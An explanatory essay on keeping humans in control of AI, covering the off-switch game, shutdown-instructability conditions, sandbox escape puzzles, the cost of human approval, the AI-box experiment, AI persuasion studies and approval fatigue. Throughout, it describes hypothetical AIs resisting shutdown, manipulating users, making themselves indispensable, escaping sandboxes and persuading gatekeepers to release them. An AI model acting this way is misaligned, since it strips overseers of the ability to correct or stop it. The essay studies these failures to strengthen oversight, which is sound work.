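*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, without consulting the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the outcome's value to the human but is uncertain what the action is worth to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same uncertainty as a random draw whose result only the human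 knows.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for her decision and she never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

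Now suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when e = 0.4. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing her.

At 0.4, the human's error rate equals the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. This holds whenever the two possible outcomes are equally large and the robot thinks the action is more likely to be good than bad. The human's advice is then worth having only as long as she makes fewer mistakes than the robot would make alone, as the following table shows:

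| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general result, in which the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting is

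Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows an action of a given value, and E[π′] is the average rate at which this probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her choices follow the action's value closely. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it just as often but at random. A very confident robot has a small σ², so even a few human mistakes can make Δ negative.

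This is sometimes the right result. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of its driving. But the robot applies the same rule to an adult whom it wrongly believes to be incompetent. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, note a related problem with the wider approach behind the game, in which an AI learns a person's values by observing her. If the AI starts with inaccurate beliefs about what she could want, it may ignore an instruction meant to correct it.

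Designers could try to keep the robot uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game in which the robot receives a noisy signal of what the human wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and this loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. An AI with access to someone's messages, purchases and medical history could have many such sources, so this dependence also weakens as the AI learns more. But a robot that has correctly learned what a person wants still tries to provide it, whereas a system that needed people only for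 their work has no reason to treat them well once it learns to replace them. Most of the safety here comes from the robot's goal, which the game takes as given.

### What human control requires

Carey and Everitt set out conditions that would keep a human in control without assuming that the AI has the right goal. Their example is a very capable chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that she never asks it to stop or, if she does ask, open a new chat window.

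They propose three conditions for what they call shutdown instructability:

- Obedience means that the system, along with anything it has created to act for it, always shuts down when the human asks.
- Vigilance means that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the system continue would be worse than stopping it. The system has to make sure that she stays vigilant, so it can't deceive or threaten her to avoid a shutdown.
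- Caution means that shutting the system down would, on average, leave the human no worse off than a neutral level, which the model sets at 0.

Together these guarantee that the system is not harmful on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks for a shutdown and the obedient system complies. The outcome is therefore at least as good as shutdown, and caution ensures that shutdown is worth at least 0.

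Caution matters especially for dependence, because without it an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose a hospital lets the medicine system run all its prescriptions, and the staff forget how to manage without it. The system then begins to favour its own drugs. If the hospital's situation before the system arrived is worth 0, letting the system continue is worth −20, and shutting it down suddenly is worth −50 because that would disrupt treatment. A vigilant director therefore doesn't ask for a shutdown. The system would obey her if she did, but the hospital is still worse off than before the system arrived. Mutual dependence, which some proposals recommend as a source of peace, makes this situation more likely.

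Carey and Everitt also consider a system that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. One of their imaginary chatbots manipulates the user, works out what she really wants and then does the opposite of what she says. It stops whenever it should, but if she came to want her instructions followed for their own sake, it would act against her wishes, so she was never in control. An obedient system that keeps her vigilant would avoid this failure, provided the change in her wishes didn't make her less vigilant.

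Even the three conditions together allow some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall effect was good enough that a vigilant user would let it continue.

None of the three earlier methods that Carey and Everitt examine meets all the conditions without strong assumptions. One, utility indifference, gives a system a compensating reward when it receives a shutdown order, so it gains nothing by preventing the order. But the system has no reason to prepare for shutdown, and may build helpers that don't stop when it does. A later version removes this problem, but still gives the system no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

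Carey and Everitt's algorithm requires a system to satisfy the three conditions while it pursues its task. They acknowledge that vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the human. If designers could write that down, they could tell the system to pursue it directly and would have little need for shutdown orders. The conditions are more useful as a standard for judging other designs. By that standard, a tether that only stops an AI from acting without a human is incomplete, because it doesn't ensure that she is well informed or that she can refuse without unacceptable consequences.

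### An AI that wants to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, instead gives the AI the primary goal of being shut down. The AI does useful work only while it can't reach the off switch. In another version, shutdown is its only goal, and people promise to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job. The AI then depends on people to keep that promise. If it became capable enough not to need them, it would switch itself off, whereas other forms of dependence would stop protecting people at that point.

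The off switch is just outside the weak inner sandbox, within reach of an AI with any dangerous ability. If designers are worried about the AI gaining unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public website that shuts the AI down the first time it visits. If they are worried about manipulation, they can add puzzles about what other people are thinking. Solving these should be easier than manipulating the staff.

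Conitzer offers an informal proof that people following this plan would never create a dangerous AI, but the proof depends on four strong assumptions. For every dangerous combination of abilities, a weaker combination must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system that can escape but is not yet dangerous before they build anything stronger. That system must choose to leave and press the button immediately. People must then stop building stronger systems.

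Each assumption could fail. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability, or capability may jump past the level they meant to test. A system previously trained to complete every task might delay its shutdown and make large changes in the world first. It might also choose a destructive way to shut itself down, or create other AIs to make sure it stays off. The last assumption may be the least likely to hold, because a company whose AI keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the AI does its job.

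The plan could also fail because people come to depend on the AI. Suppose it can't escape for years, and hospitals and power grids come to rely on it. If it then finds a way out, it switches itself off and they suddenly lose it. Conitzer therefore recommends escape puzzles that a system will either solve at once or never solve. Going back to an older model might limit the damage, but if the escape relied on a newly published discovery, the older model could use that discovery too.

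## How a required human limits speed and usefulness

Even a tether that works perfectly slows the AI down, because the AI has to wait for a person. Suppose the medicine system needs 100 hours to find a promising molecule, and the approver spends 5 of them reading proposals and typing in codes. The company then buys hardware that runs the system's part 100 times faster. The system's 95 hours shrink to 57 minutes, but the approver still takes 5 hours, so the search takes 5.95 hours and is about 17 times faster. Even infinitely fast hardware would leave her 5 hours, so no improvement to the machine can make the search more than 20 times faster.

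### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share h of the work stays at human speed and the rest runs s times faster, the whole runs

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. In the example h is 0.05 and s is 100, so the result is 1/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 16.8. As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/h, which is 20 here.

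A required human limits a system's speed as any slow step does. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* gives the example of a cook who chops vegetables for 15 minutes and roasts them for 45. Buying them ready-cut reduces the preparation to one minute, but the total time only falls from 60 minutes to 46.

| Share of the work at human speed | Speed-up if the rest runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
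|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

A tether therefore limits the overall speed-up more as the AI gets faster. Cutting the human share from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises the speed-up only from 6.9 to 9.2 when the AI is 10 times faster than people, but from about 20 to 91 when it is 1,000 times faster.

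*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar effect in a simulation of agents that must wait for authorisation. The delays remove more of the advantage of highly intelligent agents, because these agents waste little time on fruitless searching and so spend a larger share of their time waiting. The paper treats this as a reason to impose authorisation requirements, and argues that they would hold back even a superintelligence that had manipulated people into giving it control. That conclusion assumes the agent cannot bypass the requirements.

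In some work, a required human adds almost no delay. If a new drug needs six years of trials, removing the approver would save five hours out of six years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes a related point about AI that improves itself: more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward a constitutionally fixed election. Software development has fewer steps that can't be sped up, so a human approver is much more likely to be the slowest part.

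### How many reviewers approval would take

Amdahl's law describes a single job whose steps follow one another. A company can run many jobs at once, with the AI working on one while another waits for approval. This keeps the computers busy, but the requests for approval pile up.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which summarises an Anthropic blog post of September 2026, reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic doesn't make a person approve each of their actions, but we can estimate how many people that would take. We assume that each agent makes ten requests a day, for a total of 300,000, and that a reviewer works for eight hours without a break. Only the 30,000 is Anthropic's figure.

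- At 30 seconds a request, they would take 2,500 hours a day, or about 313 full-time reviewers.
- At 15 minutes a request, they would take 75,000 hours a day, or about 9,400 full-time reviewers.

Schulman's leash would need closer to fifteen minutes, because his approver has to understand the reasons for an action before agreeing to it. If the agents also work weekends and the reviewers don't, the numbers rise to about 440 and 13,100.

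Ten requests a day would also cover only a small share of these agents' decisions. Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all of those came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made over 1,000 decisions a day, so a person would review only about one in a hundred. Reviewing every decision for 30 seconds would take about 34,000 people.

Anthropic instead monitors agents in a way that uses very little human time, and almost nothing in this monitoring makes an agent wait for a human. Mint reports that software checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of these reach a human. At 15 minutes each, one person could read them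 in less than two working days.

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. It says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. An engineer who spent a tenth of her time reviewing code in 2024 would have to spend four-fifths of it to review eight times as much at the same speed. Anthropic now has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change. It tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website.

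*The Final Bottleneck*, a software developer's essay, describes two ways to deal with such a queue. One is to limit what comes in, which keeps the human in charge but reduces output. Pi, an open-source project, automatically closes proposed changes from people its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes stops accepting any for a while. The other is to have machines review machine-written work, which maintains output but leaves people to see only the small share that passes the automated checks.

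*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that people will increasingly oversee an AI by keeping authority over its objectives, its operating limits and the procedures for stepping in, rather than by reviewing each decision. At the medicine company, the approver might set a list of permitted solvents once a month instead of approving each order. This reduces h a great deal, but it also means the system needs her only once a month and not for each step.

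### Keepers who think more slowly

A human can slow an AI down by thinking more slowly than it does, as well as by having too much to read. In Vinge's 1993 essay, as retold by the online exhibition Museum of Synthetic Voices, a captive's keepers think a million times more slowly than it does. If a keeper takes a minute to consider a request, the captive experiences almost two years of waiting, which it can use to prepare for every likely reply.

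Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, gives an example with a much smaller difference in speed and no hostility. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he asks the reader to imagine a human chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten 40-hour working weeks. A one-hour meeting takes 50 hours of company time, which is more than a working week.

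In the newsletter *Import AI 435*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes a company that stops whenever its chief executive is asleep. The staff mean well, but they can't run the company that way, so they develop procedures that need fewer decisions from him and gradually move authority to people who can act in time. He keeps his title, but most of what the company does no longer goes through him. Aguirre concludes that differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control of a superintelligence impossible or meaningless even if its goals were perfectly aligned with ours.

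The analogy is a persuasive account of why a tether would come under pressure, but it doesn't show that the tether must fail. The staff can work around the chief executive because they ask him only out of custom. If every payment needed a key that he carried, the company would have to wait fifty times as long as he did. It would be very slow but still under his control. Heads of government and of large companies also direct organisations that do far more each day than they could follow. But they can't understand most of it, and Aguirre's definition of meaningful control includes comprehensibility along with the power to change goals, set limits, override decisions and shut the system down.

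A factor of fifty is not far from what AI systems achieve on some jobs. In one incident Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found and confirmed the cause in about two hours. An engineer would normally have needed two to three days, so Claude was roughly 8 to 12 times faster, counting eight hours to a day. This is a single case that Anthropic chose to publish, so it doesn't show the average speedup.

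### How much one person can correct

A human's speed limits how often she can intervene, but she also needs a suitable response each time. In 1956 the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated this as the law of requisite variety. If each disturbance calls for its own response, a controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances. With D disturbances and R responses, it can't reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R. A controller with three responses to twelve disturbances will therefore produce at least four different outcomes, even if the goal is a single outcome.

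Suppose a batch of medicine can go wrong in twelve ways, and each needs a different repair. The approver can only enter her code or withhold it, so she can't repair anything. But if she notices that something is wrong, withholding the code can be enough to prevent harm, because the batch then reaches no patient, whichever fault it has. To get good medicine out of the system, she would need many more responses, or a system that makes the repairs itself. Requisite variety therefore limits the usefulness of a simple veto more directly than its safety.

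Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. One of their conditions for control is requisite variety, which they take to include how often a controller can intervene as well as what it can do. An approver who spends 30 seconds on each decision can make 960 decisions in an eight-hour day. If the system reaches 10,000 points a day where something could go wrong, she misses more than nine in ten, however many different responses she has. A correct response can also come too late, after the situation has changed.

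Ashby's law doesn't establish that people can't control anything much more capable than themselves, though some writers take it to mean that. The approver needs responses only to the things that threaten her goal, and these may be far fewer than the AI's possible states. She can also extend her range of responses with helpers, such as software that checks each batch for known faults. Chin and colleagues add that a person can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, as when a company director no longer understands the stock system but still decides which medicines the company makes. The helpers' goals, though, have to agree closely enough with the approver's, and if the helpers are AI systems too, she has to trust some of them in order to limit the others.

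### Leaving the planning to people

Some designs avoid a backlog of requests for human approval by giving the human more of the work. She makes the plan herself and uses the AI to help her think.

In a 1993 essay, Vinge proposed intelligence amplification, which means joining a person and a computer so closely that they can do what neither could do alone. He thought this might be an easier route to superhuman ability than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. Among other things, he suggested holding chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. Such a team really does need its human, as long as she supplies thinking that the computer can't. Mixed teams could beat the best chess programs for some years, but the programs later became so strong that a human partner now adds very little.

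In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. Both use the available data to calculate which action would best achieve a goal. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user with the reasons and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to them. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route but doesn't drive the car. A tool version of the medicine system would show the chemists a ranked list of molecules, explain the ranking and do nothing further.

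Aguirre defends a version of this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and that tools can be very capable without having all three. He also wants hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI systems, to keep them from becoming too powerful or too fast. When a system's speed is limited, requiring a human step slows it proportionally less. If 5 per cent of the work happens at human speed, a system that is 1,000 times faster than people loses 98 per cent of its speed, while one that is 10 times faster loses about 31 per cent.

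In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a reply to the case for tools, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would win in the market because they can act without waiting for a person, which matters in fields like high-speed trading. He also expected agents to become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to gather, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on will learn more than one that only processes what people give it. Those choices are actions too, so a developer who wants a better tool has a reason to make it more like an agent.

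Anthropic's experience with code supports the first of these arguments. The number of lines its engineers merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, when people typed code themselves or copied snippets from a chatbot. Anthropic reports that the number began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. The models also became more capable over those years, so the shift to agents can't account for the whole rise. The company warns that lines of code measure quantity and almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

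A human in the process can still improve the result. An article at Understanding AI argues that people often give better and more detailed feedback when they have a concrete proposal in front of them. A chief executive looking at the blueprint of a new factory, for instance, might realise she forgot to ask for something. The writer expects AI to take over tactical decisions, much as a self-driving car already steers itself, while generals and executives keep the strategic ones. A reader objected that this assumes AI will never be better than those people at strategy. The objection is fair for most decisions, but it is weaker when the question is what the executive herself wants from the factory.

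### How far AI systems still needed people in 2026

How much a required human limits an AI also depends on how much the AI needs a human anyway. If the AI would fail without one, the requirement reduces its speed and usefulness very little. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which uses its own AI systems to develop new ones and reports the results itself.

Anthropic grades its AI research and development from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

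The index records how the company divides the work, so it doesn't measure how much Claude depends on people. A human may supervise a task because the rules require it, even when Claude could do it alone.

A closer measure of factual dependence is how often Claude finishes a task without needing correction. Anthropic reports that Claude did so in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though a Claude model judged success. This figure doesn't show how many of the other tasks would have failed if nobody had stepped in.

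At Anthropic, people's remaining contribution was mostly judgement about what to do. Anthropic describes a project from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

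In another test, the company compared this judgement more directly. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that knew how each session had ended preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to the human's choice in 64 per cent of cases. This sample favoured the models because the company had picked moments when the human had chosen badly. In 127 other cases where the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

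All of these numbers need some caution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is itself risky. Outsiders also dispute how much the systems speed up research. In an Anthropic survey of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions another company estimate, that overall progress would double only with an uplift about ten times the one observed. The writer guesses that making researchers about 5 times faster would be enough to double progress. If people who study this closely differ so much, nobody can put a reliable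 value on h for AI research.

Requiring a human limits how fast research can go, but the size of the effect is less clear. Anthropic considers a future in which people spend most of their time setting direction, which it describes as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share stays at human speed, research can run at most about 11 times faster if the share is 9 per cent, or 100 times faster if it is 1 per cent. A company that wants to go faster than that has to let the AI systems choose the direction too, and the systems then no longer need people to do any of the work.

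### Competition, and rules that bind everyone

Suppose two companies have the same AI, which works 100 times faster than people. One keeps a human for 5 per cent of the work and speeds up by a factor of 17. The other drops the human and speeds up by a factor of 100, making it about six times faster than the first. Schulman expected his leash to face this competitive pressure. The company that keeps the human may lose its customers before its rival's system does any visible harm.

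Human control can disappear in this way without any AI trying to escape it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* discusses a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who argue that small increases in AI capability could eventually disempower people without a coordinated attempt to seize power. Clark summarises their argument in *The Veto Variable* by saying that humans may keep their formal authority while ordinary competition takes away their real influence. For example, an approver could keep entering her code for years after her employer had made it impossible for her to refuse. According to the commentary on the paper, none of the known remedies is attractive, particularly to people who reject steering the future collectively.

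A rule that applied to every competitor would remove much of this pressure. If both companies had to keep the same 5 per cent, both would work 17 times as fast and neither would lose customers to the other. A company could then obey the rule without going out of business, though it could still save money by cheating, and a company without competitors might still dislike waiting.

Most proposals for such rules concern AI development, and they show how much agreement a binding rule would need. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to decide when the pause began and ended. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. If only one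 laboratory stopped, another would lead. Checking on rivals really is difficult, even though AI developers have an obvious interest in saying they can't stop alone.

Aguirre is more optimistic about enforcement, because only a few companies make the specialised chips and they could build limits on computation into the hardware. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Governments do not agree that such rules are needed. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for regulation and a broader slowdown, and that President Trump rejected new rules and dismissed fears about the technology as a hoax. The heads of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies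 would pace themselves safely.

A rule that requires human approval would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity a data centre uses. To enforce an approval rule, they would have to visit every company that runs agents. The records there could show that a person spent fifteen minutes on a request before approving it, but not whether she had understood it.

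## How reliable the human is as a safeguard

An approver who spends fifteen minutes on a request can still approve a dangerous one. The system may persuade her that the request is safe, or she may have stopped paying attention after hundreds of harmless ones. After a year of working with the system, she may have become too fond of it to refuse. Any of these would defeat confinement or dependence on a human, even if the technical controls worked perfectly.

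### The AI-box experiment

The best-known test of a gatekeeper grew out of an argument between Yudkowsky and people who kept telling him that an AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel would be safe, because its operators could always refuse to release it. He replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI would make them want to release it. To settle the matter, he offered to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, and to pay the gatekeeper $10 for not letting him out. Nathan Russell accepted in March 2002 and let him out. David McFadzean also let him out that July, with $20 at stake.

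After these two games, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for future ones:

- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but can resist in any way he likes, including ignoring the arguments or dropping out of character.
- The AI player may lie, and decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply declare that he has supplied one.
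- The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly. The AI player doesn't win by getting him to accept a blueprint or a limited internet connection that a real AI could use to escape.
- Neither player ever reveals what happened in the chat, apart from the outcome, unless both agree.

People then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. He played three more games, won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

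Others have repeated the game with mixed results. According to LessWrong, Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times and won many games but not all. He set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. To find out whether the win as the AI was luck, Tuxedage accepted the two highest bids to play that role again and lost both games, one after two and a half hours and about 13,000 words.

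The people Yudkowsky wanted to play against said they couldn't imagine anything that would make them release an AI. A single win shows that such confidence can be misplaced. But the games can't show how often gatekeepers would give in. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

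The secrecy rule makes the games even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading a transcript and claiming that they would have resisted. But without a transcript nobody can check whether the winning argument would work outside a game. A player might, for instance, release the AI because he thinks a surprising result will make people take the danger seriously.

Money also seems to have mattered, since Yudkowsky and Tuxedage both lost games with higher stakes. The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the third game later said he had tried not to care about the money because he was curious about the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a strong outside reason to win, and he continued to support confinement. However, a cash prize gives a player a reason to refuse even when he thinks his character would agree. A real gatekeeper would have serious reasons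 both to refuse, such as fear of a disaster, and to agree, such as hope for a cure.

In most other ways the game is easier for the gatekeeper than the real job would be, because the opponent is human and the game lasts only a couple of hours. A real gatekeeper with a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in on any day would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of giving in at least once in 1,000 working days, or about four years.

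A real gatekeeper can take her time, though. In the comments on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, one reader says he would answer a real AI by asking for a night to think and consulting other intelligent people. This wouldn't help under Yudkowsky's rules, because the AI player can skip ahead to the next day and the gatekeeper can't talk to his friends. A company could require both steps before any decision to release a system, but its decisions would be slower.

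### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion by actual AI systems, with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

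The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to elite debaters, including four world champions. All but the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in agreement they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
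| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

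The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. A company could easily impose the same limit on messages to the approver, but she would then have fewer of the facts she needs, and the system would still be as persuasive as a coached champion.

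Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell them apart. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found no consistent advantage for the truth. Language models allowed to lie could strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Later corrections reversed the harmful effect, which is a reason to give the approver a second briefing from someone who has checked the system's claims. That person would need the expertise to recognise false claims and the time to look for them.

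### From changing an opinion to obtaining release

A gatekeeper has more reason to resist than the people in these experiments. They had no instructions to refuse and could lose at most £1, while she has a standing order not to release the system and might lose her job if she did. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to higher stakes. Moving a few points on a scale is also a much smaller change than deciding to break a rule. The gatekeeper would know that she was talking to an AI, but this may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive.

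When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. That decline doesn't help if the gatekeeper can release the system at once. A compulsory wait before release might help, but the researchers followed up too late to measure how much of the effect disappears in a day or a week.

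People may also learn to distrust a persuasive AI. According to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people comply less over repeated interactions once they learn that the AI is unreliable. But a system could avoid this by being reliable until it seeks approval for something harmful. If the medicine system's last forty molecules have all worked, the approver has good reason to believe what it tells her about the next one.

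Instead of asking for release, the system could ask her to approve a molecule whose effects she doesn't fully understand, a decision she makes every day. Yudkowsky's rules exclude this kind of trick, so his games test only part of the danger.

One safeguard against a system that directly asks to be released is to have it talk only to people who can't release it. Yudkowsky suggested similar variants of his game, including one where the gatekeeper is physically able to free the AI but not entitled to, and one where a whole committee has to agree. At the medicine company, the approver might only be able to send a written recommendation to a director who never talks to the system. The system would then have to persuade the director through the approver, in a text that other people could check. But the director would know less about the system than the approver does, and the approver would still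 approve the molecules.

Another remedy is to withhold the system's arguments from whoever reviews its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that reviews a coding agent's actions this way. The software receives the user's requests and the agent's next action, but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic also gave it the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, it became worse at recognising actions the user hadn't authorised.

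A human approver could also judge the AI's requests without seeing its explanations, but she would lose context. If she saw only an order for a toxic solvent, she might not know what it was for. Anthropic's software sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it wants to cancel or invented it. This approach is also hard to combine with Schulman's leash, which requires the AI to explain its reasons.

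### Automation bias and approval fatigue

A gatekeeper can also fail without any pressure from the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions and look less carefully for evidence against them. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering one request after another. A reliable system makes both more likely, because a person who has read 500 harmless requests expects the next one to be harmless.

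Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93 per cent. These rates alone reveal little about how carefully users check requests, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 per cent of them if 97 per cent were safe.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request per tester with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to justify having software approve most actions by default, and it reports that this software blocked 89 per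 cent of the same commands.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants with no professional software background did better. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed each action individually still let through about 40 per cent of the seven. They had far fewer requests to read than many programmers do, and the requests concerned familiar things such as spending money or deleting files. The effect of a programming command can be much harder to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code hidden in the script.

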